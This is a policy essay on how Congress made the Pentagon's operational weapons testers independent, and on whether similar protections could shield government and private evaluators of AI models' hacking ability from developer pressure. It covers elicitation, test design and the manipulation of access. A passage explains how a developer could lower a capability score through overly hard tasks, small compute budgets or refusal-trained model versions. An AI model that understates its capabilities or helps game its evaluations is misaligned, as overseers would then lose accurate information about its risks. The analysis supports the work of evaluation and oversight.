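# Statutory independence of Pentagon operational testing as a precedent for evaluators of AI cyber capability

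## Weapons testers, AI evaluators and the people with a stake in their results

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is a civilian official in the US Defense Department who oversees tests of new weapons under realistic combat conditions and reports the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983. Until then, the Pentagon's senior testing official had worked for the official in charge of developing weapons, and some senators had come to think this arrangement made the tests unreliable. The test director and staff make up the test office, which Pentagon documents abbreviate as DOT&E.

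Newer groups of testers, in government institutes and private organizations, evaluate the most capable AI models to find out, among other things, how well they can break into computer systems. The companies that train the models (the developers) have a large stake in the results. They also control much of what a tester needs, starting with the model itself. The 1983 law is relevant as a precedent because, if legal independence protected weapons testers from the people whose weapons they tested, something similar might protect AI evaluators. Whether it would depends first on what the pressure on testers consists of, which Pentagon records document at length.

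### Two kinds of weapons test

The U.S. Code defines operational testing as the field test of a weapon, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether it is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if it can do its job against an enemy, and suitable if it keeps working in the hands of the troops who carry, load and repair it. The definition also covers who uses the weapon, described in a 1997 report by GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, as "typical military users."

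Developmental testing comes before operational testing. It helps engineers design a system and verifies that the system meets its technical specifications and complies with its contract, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of testing in the Air Force.

Suppose a contract calls for a field radio with a range of ten kilometers. In a developmental test, engineers place two radios ten kilometers apart on open ground and check that the signal gets through. In an operational test, soldiers with ordinary training carry the radios through wooded hills at night while someone jams the frequency, and the tester checks whether their orders arrive. A radio can pass the first test and fail the second even if both tests are accurate.

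### How a program can shape a test without lying

A program office is responsible for developing and buying a particular weapon on cost and on schedule. Senator William Roth, a Delaware Republican, described the position of its officials at a hearing on June 23, 1983 (statement reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). Roth said a weapon project "creates a momentum of its own." The contractor's jobs and profits depend on reaching production, and military officers and civilians inside the Pentagon have their reputations at stake. Roth thought the wish to move quickly also had many benefits, provided that somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

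In the blog's own, harsher account of career incentives, program managers pay for tests out of their development money, are rewarded for fielding a weapon and have usually moved on by the time its failings come to light. This is one commentator's opinion, but it fits what government auditors told the Senate at the same hearing. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, testified for GAO that decision makers had not given test results enough weight "because of enormous pressures to proceed with production." Most of the sources of pressure GAO listed were respectable, such as a program's national priority, the seriousness of the threat and long manufacturing lead times, but it also listed special interest groups.

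Conahan's best example is a set of new electronics for the B-52 bomber, a multibillion-dollar program. The Air Force approved the system for production in July 1979 but did not begin operational testing until June 1980. It was eager to replace the old equipment and gave the testers one year. They had only a few of the simulators of Soviet radars and jammers that a proper test required, and some of those malfunctioned, but the testing went ahead. In its test report, the Air Force acknowledged the limits and recommended filling the gaps with computer simulation. The test manager then told GAO that the necessary simulations did not exist, and that he had been unable to satisfy himself that the system could counter the threat. The Air Force deployed it, planning to make any needed modifications later.

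Nobody in that story misreported a result. Before testing began, the schedule and older decisions about equipment had already determined how much the testers could learn. As of 1981, American simulators covered 61 percent of the known types of surface-to-air missile radar, 27 percent of airborne intercept radars and none of the airborne jammers. Optimism had a similar effect in the case of the F/A-18 fighter. In 1982 the Navy's own test force found deficiencies in the aircraft's attack role, including too short a range, and recommended against approving it for service. The Navy recommended full production that December because it felt that it had corrected the problems or would do so. It may have had good reason to believe this, but the people making the judgment wanted the aircraft.

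### From the M16 to the 1983 vote

Popular accounts trace the 1983 law to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a 2025 fact sheet from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives this explanation, as does a 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office protesting the 2025 cuts to the test office. Both weapons' problems played a part, though the dates make the history less straightforward.

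Time's *Defense Powder Pains* explained that the new gunpowder used in the M16 in combat raised the rifle's rate of fire from about 850 to 1,000 shots a minute and left a residue that clogged the faster-moving parts, so the rifle tended to jam. A later Pentagon field trial in Panama found the rifle significantly less reliable than the factory acceptance tests had implied. Soldiers wrote home about the jams, and their parents forwarded the letters to Congress, according to a history of the rifle's problems on the site Bunk. The House Armed Services Committee published its *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* on October 19, 1967. Within three weeks, the Army's chief of staff had ordered an intensive review of how the Army had evaluated and adopted the weapon.

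The call for an independent tester came soon afterward. President Nixon appointed a Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, headed by Metropolitan Life Insurance chairman Gilbert Fitzhugh, to study the Pentagon's organization. In July 1970 it delivered 113 recommendations, by *Time*'s count. One appendix, the *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970), drew on interviews with more than 60 specialists. It found the quality of operational testing "very uneven" and its supervision at the top of the department inadequate. It also described a "disturbing (and apparently increasing) tendency" to treat success in functional testing, its term for tests against contract specifications, as evidence that a weapon would work in battle. Within the armed services, testing went best where the testers reported directly to the service's chief and belonged to neither the developer nor the user, but that independence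 met considerable resistance within the services.

The staff recommended a testing group under civilian leadership, with a substantial budget of its own, reporting to the deputy secretary of defense. The economist George Stigler went further in remarks added to the panel's report, calling operational testing "almost non-existent" in weapons buying, according to Acquisition Talk's *4 recommendations from George Stigler on weapons acquisition* (2019). The staff's appendix carried a notice that the panel did not necessarily endorse it. The staff thought it improbable that operational tests could finish in time to support a "go-no go" recommendation on starting production unless the Pentagon radically changed how it bought weapons. Thirteen years later Congress tied production to operational tests anyway, but it applied the condition only to full production and allowed the first limited batches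 to go ahead.

Testing improved during the 1970s, as Conahan acknowledged. But the Director of Defense Test and Evaluation, who supervised testing across the Pentagon, still reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, who was responsible for both developing and testing weapons. Asman (1983), in *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a paper supporting reform from the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the department to students who write and grade their own exams.

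Four senators led the effort to change this. David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, named them in *Operational Test and Evaluation* (Pryor, 1995), a Senate speech defending the office against abolition, as himself and the Republicans Roth, Nancy Kassebaum and Charles Grassley. Their bill, S. 1170, would create a civilian director, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, who would set testing policy, review test plans and their funding, and tell the secretary of defense whether each test had been adequate and whether the weapon was fit for combat. Conahan endorsed the aim but said GAO had not studied how the Pentagon should organize itself. He called the new director "one way to accomplish the job" and said another might be to let the services' existing test agencies report directly to the secretary, and perhaps to committees of Congress.

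When GAO showed the Pentagon a draft report on the department's missing simulators and targets, officials replied that existing policies and procedures addressed the problems. The department was also trying to buy weapons faster, and critics of the bill feared more bureaucracy and longer delays. Asman answered that an independent office would delay only the weapons that did not work. But a rule that makes production wait for a test report also delays weapons that work, so it is justified only if the delays do less harm than the failures it prevents.

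On July 14, 1983, the Senate adopted Pryor's amendment to the annual defense authorization bill by 91 votes to 5, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The margin probably overstates support for the idea. Aviation Week's hostile editorial *A Bad Idea for Testing* (1983) said Senate leaders had accepted the amendment as a compromise, "at least for the moment," while they were trying to pass the whole bill before the August recess and save the MX nuclear missile. The final bill passed the Senate by 83 to 8 on September 13 (Voteview, *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 234*) and the House by 266 to 152 two days later (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 322*). Those later votes were on the entire defense program, so they are weak evidence of views on testing. The bill became law on September 24, 1983. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger then waited more than a year to appoint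 the testing office's first director, according to a critic of the office in the Washington Examiner's *They Only Say No*.

### The Sergeant York before and after the law

The Sergeant York was a weapon with two radar-directed 40-millimeter guns, which the Army wanted for protecting its forward troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of the weapons for about $4 billion and to field them in six and a half years by testing less than usual before production. In May 1981 it signed a contract with Ford Aerospace that included three yearly options to buy more at fixed prices. Each option came due on a set date, whether or not the weapon was ready. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the fullest account of the program, concludes that the good prices pressured officials to keep buying on schedule despite the weapon's technical problems. By the time the testing law passed,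 the Army had exercised two options and ordered 146 of the weapons.

Congress therefore had incomplete information about the gun in 1983. Conahan told the senators that the Army's operational test agency had identified several limitations, such as the gun's susceptibility to electronic noise, and that the Pentagon had left all of them out of the data sheet it sent to Congress. Connor (1984), testifying for GAO, gave a more striking example. The Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles to demonstrate the gun's durability and reliability. Because time ran short and the gun kept breaking down, the Army fired about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles. Congress learned only that there had been fewer test events than planned.

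The famous failures, including that of the Sergeant York air defense gun, came after the law. The first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battlefield environment ended in June 1985. In developmental tests completed a month earlier, it had met or exceeded 141 of 163 contract specifications, although Army evaluators thought seven of the 22 misses particularly significant. After the operational test, the Army judged the gun significantly better than the weapon it was to replace, with some shortcomings still to correct. The new test director, Jack Krings, judged it only marginally better than the other air defense weapons available, ineffective at its mission, and unsuitable for combat because it was too often out of order. They disagreed partly because they compared the gun with different weapons, so the disagreement does not prove that the Army overlooked the evidence. But Defense Secretary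 Weinberger now had a second assessment, from someone with no stake in the gun, and he accepted it. He cancelled the program on August 27, 1985, after Ford Aerospace had delivered 64 guns.

Congress had meanwhile made the old mistake of confusing developmental tests with operational ones. According to Time, legislators had agreed to release more money for the gun only if Weinberger certified that it met "the performance specifications of its contract." This is a developmental standard, and the gun, which met 141 of 163 specifications, was close to meeting it. Ford's warranty likewise covered only the specifications, which the contractor had to meet under controlled conditions, and not performance in operational tests.

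The Sergeant York contributed to the 1983 law mainly through the reporting that GAO exposed. Its cancellation is better evidence of what the new office could do than of why the law passed. When GAO explained the law in 1997, it mentioned conflicts of interest in the acquisition community's oversight of operational tests, which had led to inadequate tests and to weapons that performed poorly in the field. Those conflicts of interest, rather than the jammed rifle, are the part of the law's origin that is relevant to AI.

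### Testing AI models for hacking ability

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The evaluator connects the model to software that lets it run commands and programs and read the output, then gives it a target. Small tests are modeled on hacking contests. The evaluator hides a string of text inside a deliberately flawed program, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the string. Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. The model has to get into one computer, collect passwords, move on to others and reach something valuable, such as a customer database. The evaluator records how many steps the model completed, how often and at what cost. Some evaluators also have models look for unknown flaws in real software.

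The contest puzzles resemble developmental tests because they check separate skills under controlled conditions. A range is closer to an operational test, especially if it has active defenders and alarms, which many ranges lack.

The result of a capability test depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget and repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in one time in ten. An evaluator who allows one attempt will most likely record a failure. An evaluator who allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 percent. Two honest evaluators can therefore report different results for the same model. A reader who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the evaluator did too little to draw out its ability.

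Developers care about these scores because they have tied decisions to them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. Google DeepMind's framework has comparable thresholds. A finding of strong hacking ability can delay a launch, limit who may use the model or draw regulators' attention. It can also help sales, because companies can use the same skills to find holes in their own defenses, and appeal to investors, who like powerful models. A program office nearly always wants its weapon to do well, but an AI developer may want a low score, a high one, or a high score together with a finding that its safeguards work. An evaluator therefore cannot correct for the pressure by assuming that it always pushes scores the same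 way.

Developers' own staff do much of this testing. The main American government evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It tests American and foreign models, and their ability to carry out cyberattacks is one of its main subjects. The UK AI Security Institute, in the British government's science and technology department, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It builds cyber ranges and tests models before and after release.

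Third-party evaluators are private organizations outside both the developers and government. One is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for estimating the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its tasks include cybersecurity problems, but unlike firms such as Irregular, it does not specialize in hacking. Irregular, a security company called Pattern Labs until 2025, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

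### Developer pressure and its five channels

Developer pressure is any influence a developer has, whatever its motive, on the choice of evaluator, the test, the access given, the payment or the published finding. Withholding a model's inner workings counts as pressure whether the developer wants to protect a trade secret or hide a bad result, because the effect on what the evaluator can learn is the same. Each of these five kinds of influence had a counterpart in the Pentagon.

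The first is the *choice of evaluator*. A developer that picks its own tester can avoid the strict ones, which gives testers who want to be invited back a reason to be lenient. Weapons programs sometimes ran tests themselves. Connor described a seven-month reliability test of the Sergeant York that the Army called off because the prototypes were too deficient for its developmental testers to work with. The project manager and the contractor then ran a smaller version.

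*Test design* covers the tasks, the time limit, the number of attempts and the score that counts as dangerous. Asman complained that the services tested weapons against easy targets with no enemy present, and often lowered the standard when the results were poor. An AI developer that wants a reassuring result can instead gain from tasks that are too hard or a computing budget that is too small.

*Access* is what the evaluator needs from the developer to test at all: the right version of the model, enough time before release, and technical records. If the only available version has been trained to refuse hacking requests, the evaluator may measure its refusals instead of its hacking ability. The Army's plan for the Sergeant York restricted access to the contractors and their information, partly to avoid leaks of proprietary data and partly to reduce the chance of a protest from the losing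 bidder. GAO thought that limiting early surveillance to a few officials had helped create "an atmosphere of unwarranted optimism."

*Payment* includes fees, free computing time and the prospect of future contracts. Roth complained in 1983 that the Pentagon's testing director had no direct say over test funds and had to go through the under secretary who bought the weapons. A panel of the president's science advisers had already warned in 1969 that money for testing often competed, inside each service, with money for developing new equipment.

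The last channel is *publication*. A developer may review an evaluator's report before it appears, or publish its own summary in the document that accompanies a new model. Congress got its weapons data in a similar way, from summary data sheets that the Pentagon wrote. GAO criticized those sheets in 1979 and 1980, and Conahan's auditors checked 14 more in 1983. The sheet on the Tomahawk cruise missile omitted the numbers of test flights and failures and overstated the missile's accuracy with a conventional warhead. The F/A-18 sheet left out the aircraft's short range, which the Navy's own testers had reported.

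## Who appoints, removes and commands the tester

A developer or program office has the most control over a tester who works for it. Organizational independence removes that control by ensuring that nobody with a stake in the result can appoint, dismiss or give orders to the tester. A tester can have this independence and still lack money, data or permission to publish, so Congress wrote separate protections for those. The term is also vague unless it specifies whom the tester is independent from, since every public official has a boss who may care about the result too.

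### The terms of the director's job

Congress addressed the test director's organizational independence in subsections (a) to (d) of section 139 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. Under the current text, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints the director "from civilian life" with the Senate's consent. This excludes serving officers, whose promotions depend on a service that wants its weapons. The president must choose "solely on the basis of fitness" and without regard to party, but only the Senate, through its confirmation vote, can enforce that requirement.

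The president may also remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. Congress set no waiting period, no deadline for the explanation and no list of acceptable reasons, so a president willing to give a vague or embarrassing reason can dismiss a director immediately.

Subsection (b) makes the director the principal adviser on operational testing to the secretary of defense, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the under secretary for research and engineering. The director also sets testing policy for the whole department, including the armed services, but does so "by authority of the Secretary of Defense."

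Subsection (c) contains the independence clause. The director must "consult closely" with the two under secretaries, but the director and the director's staff are independent of them and of everyone else in the department who is responsible for acquisition, including the program offices. Covering the staff matters because an under secretary with no power over the director might otherwise pressure an analyst whose performance review he signed. Congress did not define "independent," but on an ordinary reading, acquisition officials cannot give the testers orders or decide their careers. They can still argue with the testers, and the duty to consult guarantees them an opportunity to do so.

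Under subsection (d), the director may not be given responsibility for developmental testing but may advise the people who do it. This is probably because developmental testers help to fix a weapon. If the director had approved a field radio's antenna after the engineering tests, and the radio then failed in the hills, the director would be judging a mistake they had helped to make. The drawback is that the director can only advise on faults early on, when they are cheapest to fix.

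### Forty years of amendments

The reporting line has changed more than the other provisions. The 1983 law had the director report directly to the secretary, "without intervening review or approval." In 1986 Congress added that the director reported to the secretary "personally," which made it harder for the secretary to have an aide receive the reports.

In 1986 Congress also added the under secretary for acquisition to the section as one of the officials whom the director advised, but it did not add that official to the independence clause. The clause still covered only the Pentagon's research chief and others "responsible for research and development," because the senior testing official had worked for the research chief until 1983. For seven years after the 1986 change, the director's independence from the under secretary rested on the assumption that the under secretary was also responsible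 for research. The bar on developmental testing was not in the 1983 law either; Congress added it in 1987.

In 1993 Congress closed the gap by rewriting the independence clause to name the under secretary for acquisition and cover everyone "responsible for acquisition." The same provision struck out the sentence about reporting to the secretary, which was the only sentence in the section that settled whom the director worked for.

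Congress restored part of the loss in 1994 by letting the director communicate views directly to the secretary and the deputy secretary "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official" in the department. This is weaker than the 1986 wording. Suppose a secretary places the test office under an assistant secretary for administration, who has no role in buying weapons, and the assistant secretary stops paying for test observers to travel. The 1986 wording would have let the director reply that the secretary was, by law, personally the director's boss. Now the director can take the complaint straight to the secretary, but the secretary can ignore it.

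The practical difference may be small, since a secretary who does not want to listen can also ignore a direct report. Congress seems to regard the right to communicate as a standard protection for officials who bring unwelcome analysis. It gave the same right to the Pentagon official who checks what weapons will cost, as PolicyRisk's *§139a Director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation* sets out.

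The most recent change became law on December 18, 2025. The version of section 139 on the federal government's govinfo site that August listed six duties for the director. Section 1801 of Public Law 119-60 added a new duty ahead of those six, requiring the director to ensure that operational tests are "aligned with" the objectives of the defense acquisition system and support those objectives.

Read mildly, this means that tests should finish in time to be useful and should answer the questions that buyers face. Few testers would object, since even a perfect test does little good if troops already have the weapon when it ends. But a program manager could also argue that any test that delays a weapon fails to support a system whose purpose is to supply weapons. Congress did not change subsection (c), so the program manager still cannot give the director orders. But the program manager can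 now base an argument on the director's own job description, and the secretary, to whom subsection (c) does not apply, would rule on it. The amendment is too new to know which reading will win. Congress also showed some support for the office in the same act by telling the secretary to request enough money for the director's work.

### Independent of the buyers, but not of the secretary

The director is therefore independent of the two under secretaries, the program offices and everyone else who buys weapons, but not of the secretary or the president. That independence was enough in the Sergeant York case because Weinberger was willing to take the test director's word over the Army's. The arrangement works when the pressure comes from below the secretary and the secretary wants to know the truth.

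In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Carroll Quade to perform the director's duties in the same memorandum that cut the office's staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*. Quade was then the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, and so knew the work, but also came from a service whose weapons the office judges. Quade took over without a Senate vote, which would have given senators a chance to consider that possible conflict.

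An acting director has less protection than a confirmed one. The president must explain a director's removal to Congress, but probably no one has to explain why a secretary has passed the director's duties from one temporary holder to another. An acting director keeps the job only as long as the secretary is content. A secretary can therefore avoid the safeguards in subsection (a) by leaving the post without a permanent holder. This does not prove that Quade's judgments were softer than a confirmed director's would have been, and a confirmed director can be timid too.

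The same memorandum shows the limits of subsection (c). Hegseth directed Steven Morani, who was performing the duties of the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, to end the test office's contractor support within seven days. Section 139 makes the test office independent of that under secretary, but the order came from the secretary, and Morani was only to carry it out.

Congress has given inspectors general, the internal auditors and investigators of federal departments, stronger protection than it has given the test director. The president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments with the Senate's consent and without regard to party, much as with the test director. But the Inspector General Act bars a department's head from stopping an audit or investigation, except in some sensitive matters such as war plans. Nothing in section 139(a) to (d) forbids the secretary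 of defense to stop an evaluation. A president who wants to remove an inspector general must give Congress the reasons 30 days in advance. Since 2022, a temporary inspector general has normally had to come from the staff of an inspector general's office, which would have excluded someone like Quade.

Even these protections did not keep inspectors general in their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's, without the required 30 days' notice. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, partly because the president could have given notice and dismissed them again a month later. A notice rule delays a dismissal and creates a public argument over it, which may deter a president who would find that argument politically damaging.

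### Government AI evaluators

CAISI has much less law behind it than the Pentagon's test office. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the former AI Safety Institute under that name in June 2025. In a set of slides, NIST (2025) describes Lutnick as announcing the change "under the direction of President Trump." Another secretary can reorganize the center by announcement too. The center, which is part of NIST, has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although bills and most commentary use the older initials.

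CAISI's leadership has been just as unsettled. Collin Burns left the director's job in less than a week (24matins, 2026, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*), and the Associated Press reports that the department fired its new director that April within days of hiring. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Fall gave no public reason. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became CAISI's acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Section 139 does not address resignations, but if it had applied, the Senate would have voted on Burns and Fall before they started, and the president would have had to give Congress a reason for the April dismissal.

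In November the post was still vacant. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two anonymous former officials who said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics told the AP they feared the center might alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

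The reformers of 1983 wanted to move Pentagon testers closer to the top, and a direct line to the secretary of defense bypassed the weapons buyers, who worked below the secretary. AI developers are outside the government and can take their case to the White House themselves, so the Pentagon's history supports the second view less than it can seem to. "Making CAISI the AI agency we need," a July 2026 commentary in *Transformer*, describes that year's export control decisions on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to. CAISI was only peripherally involved. If that account is right, a direct line to the White House would expose CAISI more to the developers' influence.

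The main difficulty in copying section 139(c) for AI is that pressure on CAISI's testers could come from their own superiors. No developer appoints CAISI's director or gives its staff orders, so CAISI already has the kind of independence from developers that Congress had to create inside the Pentagon. But NIST describes the center as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, and gives it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Neither task is improper, but together they mix promoting a product with testing it, much as the Pentagon did before 1983. A clause modeled on section 139(c) would have to make CAISI's testers independent of the officials who promote the AI industry, and those officials may include the ones who run the center.

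The British and European evaluators are also part of bodies that promote the industry. The EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, is part of the European Commission.

| Office | Legal basis | Parent body | Who can replace the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon test office | Section 139 of title 10, first enacted in 1983 | US Defense Department | The president, who must give Congress the reasons |
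| CAISI | The commerce secretary's decision of 2025 | NIST, in the US Commerce Department | The Commerce Department's leaders |
| UK AI Security Institute | A government decision of 2023, with no act of Parliament | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department, under civil service rules |
| EU AI Office | A Commission decision of January 2024, with duties under the EU AI Act | The Commission's directorate-general for digital policy | The Commission, under its staff rules |

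The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three AI evaluators. The Commission can reorganize the office or replace its director, but it can't drop the task of supervising models unless the European Parliament and the member states amend the AI Act. British ministers could close or merge their institute without a vote in Parliament. The AP puts the UK institute's annual budget at about eight times CAISI's $10 million. A budget that size makes an office more useful to the government and perhaps harder to close, but it doesn't protect the director from dismissal.

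### Bills to put CAISI into law

Several bills in Congress would give CAISI a statutory basis. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for one of them, H.R. 9363, in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill, sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032. Obernolte called the sum insufficient. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million and to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right figures.

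The bill differs greatly from section 139 in how the director is chosen. In the text before the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary, acting through an under secretary, appoints the director and must ensure that the person is experienced and qualified. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a broader draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), also leaves the appointment to the commerce secretary, according to Kelley (2026) in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Under another House bill, H.R. 8516 (listed by Bill Sponsor), the director of NIST would establish the center if Congress provided the money.

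A statute of this kind would still stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the center alone, and it would keep the center's duties the same from one administration to the next. But the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them unless Congress provides otherwise, so a director appointed by the secretary would be about as easy to replace as now.

### Trump v. Slaughter

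Congress might try to go further than section 139 by letting a president dismiss the head of an AI testing agency only "for cause," such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court made this much harder on June 29, 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission this way. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such protection.

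The majority reasoned from the constitutional clause that vests the executive power in a president, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If all executive power belongs to one person, officials who use any of it are using the president's, so the president must be able to remove them at will. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises it when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties," for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition," which a new AI agency would lack.

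The ruling does not threaten section 139, since Congress never limited the president's power to dismiss the test director. For a new AI evaluator, it probably rules out for-cause protection for any agency head who can license testers or block a model's release. It leaves more room to protect an "inferior officer," an official with limited authority who works under a superior such as a department head. The Court has twice upheld limits on removing certain inferior officers appointed by department heads. Before *Slaughter*, it described the officers who could be protected this way as having "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority."

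A CAISI director who only ran tests and wrote up findings might fit that description, though the Congressional Research Service warns that the reasoning in *Slaughter* puts even this in question. The powers that would best help an evaluator stand up to a developer, such as the power to demand access to a model, are powers over private parties, and each one weakens the legal case for protecting the evaluator's head from removal. If Congress had the president appoint the CAISI director, as with the Pentagon's test director, the Senate would gain a vote on the director, but the appointment would be less like those for which the Court has allowed removal protection.

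Congress could still slow a president down by putting a board in charge of testing, requiring a quorum before the board acts, and requiring votes from both parties to change a finding. The president could dismiss the members but would need the Senate to confirm new ones. But a board without a quorum cannot publish anything, and a developer that expects a bad result may prefer that.

Private evaluators avoid the problem in one respect, because no president can dismiss the head of METR, but some proposals would give the government some power over them. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the Obernolte and Trahan draft would make CAISI the main licensor of independent verification organizations, which are private evaluators that assess AI systems under a public license. A commerce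 secretary who could replace CAISI's director at will would then have some influence over which private testers kept their licenses.

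## Who decides whether a test is adequate

Even if no program office can dismiss the test director, it could still design the test that the director supervises. The office might supply two missiles instead of twenty, or choose a range with no enemy radars. The director could then report honestly on a test that had little chance of finding anything wrong. Congress dealt with this by giving the director separate powers over the test itself.

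A test is adequate if, as planned and carried out, it can support the conclusion drawn from it, whether or not the equipment passes. Suppose soldiers carry a new field radio through wooded hills at night and every order arrives, but nobody jams the frequency. The radio has passed, and the Army still doesn't know whether it works against an enemy with a jammer. An inadequate test can also make good equipment look bad, for instance if the soldiers received the wrong batteries for the radio.

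Whether a test is adequate depends on the conclusion drawn from it. One successful break-in shows that an AI model can break into a particular simulated network, but a hundred failures may not show that it can't. A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards needs a finding that the model can't do something, which takes a more demanding test.

### The director's powers before, during and after a test

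Most of the director's powers over tests are in section 4171 of title 10, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*. They apply to major defense acquisition programs, which are weapons programs above a certain size and any others that the director designates. A program office therefore cannot avoid the director simply by keeping its program small. The test office keeps a list of the programs whose testing it oversees.

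The director's first power is to decide whether a test plan is adequate. Under subsection (b), nobody may conduct operational testing of a major program until the director has approved the plan in writing. The approval also covers projected funding, since even a good plan can't produce a good test without enough money. Under section 4171, a director could have refused to approve the plan for the B-52's electronics, which the Air Force tested with too few radar simulators. The Air Force would then have had to find more simulators or wait, and waiting would have delayed full production, which a major program can't enter without the director's report. The drawback is that a refusal causes the same delay even when the weapon works well.

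Under subsection (c), the director decides how many articles, or complete examples of the weapon, the Pentagon buys for operational testing of a major program. For smaller programs, the armed service's own operational test agency decides. The number limits what anybody can learn from the test. If a program office could hold the test to three missiles, a missile that hits its target only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of a perfect score.

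A good plan helps little if the people running the test don't follow it. Section 139(e), in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, lets the director send observers to both the test and its preparations. Observers who saw only the test might miss a contractor's engineer tuning each radio by hand the night before. The armed services must also promptly report the results of all their operational tests and any related studies to the director.

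The same subsection gives the director access to all records and data in the Defense Department that the director "considers necessary" for the job, so the director, not the office that holds the records, decides what is relevant. In 2018 Congress added prompt access to data about the computer models and simulations that the services propose to use in testing, including the evidence that those models match reality. The right covers records "in the Department of Defense," so it seems not to cover a contractor's records that the Pentagon has never obtained. That limit would be serious for AI, because the developer is in the contractor's position and holds nearly everything an evaluator would want to see.

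Congress also specified, in subsection (h), that an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the operational test a program must complete before full production. A test may still combine simulation with work in the field.

The test office insisted on simulator trials for the F-35 fighter. The formal operational test began in December 2018. American test ranges could not reproduce the number and variety of modern air defenses that the F-35 would face in a major war, so the plan included 64 trials in a detailed simulator that the Navy was building. The simulator was years late, and pilots finished most of the flying long before it was ready. The test office held that the flights alone were not an adequate test, and pilots did not complete the simulator trials until September 2023. The manufacturer delivered hundreds of aircraft in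 the meantime. But if the office had accepted the flights alone, it would have approved a test that left out the enemy's best defenses.

After the test, the director must write a report giving separate opinions on whether the test was adequate and whether its results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. A director can therefore report that a weapon did well in an inadequate test. The second opinion covers only the items "actually tested," so it does not extend to a version the manufacturer builds later.

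### Section 218 and the exchange of approval for data

That limit causes trouble with software. If a program changes every month, troops in the fall use a different version from the one testers examined in the spring. Section 218 of Public Law 119-60, enacted in December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to set up an alternative testing pathway meant to deliver weapons faster "while maintaining independent oversight of evaluation outcomes." Under this pathway, the director loses some powers and gains others.

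| Part of the test | Ordinary major program | Program under section 218 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The director must approve it in writing before testing | The armed service writes a test strategy and a data strategy; the director may criticize them but may not demand approval |
| Number of articles | The director decides | No specific rule, but the director may not require a particular test plan |
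| Initial operational test | The program must complete it before full production | The program is exempt |
| Raw data | The director may see any department records the director considers necessary | The director has unrestricted access to the services' data, and the government must own all raw test data |
| Director's assessment | A report when testing ends | Continuing evaluation, with a summary in the annual report |

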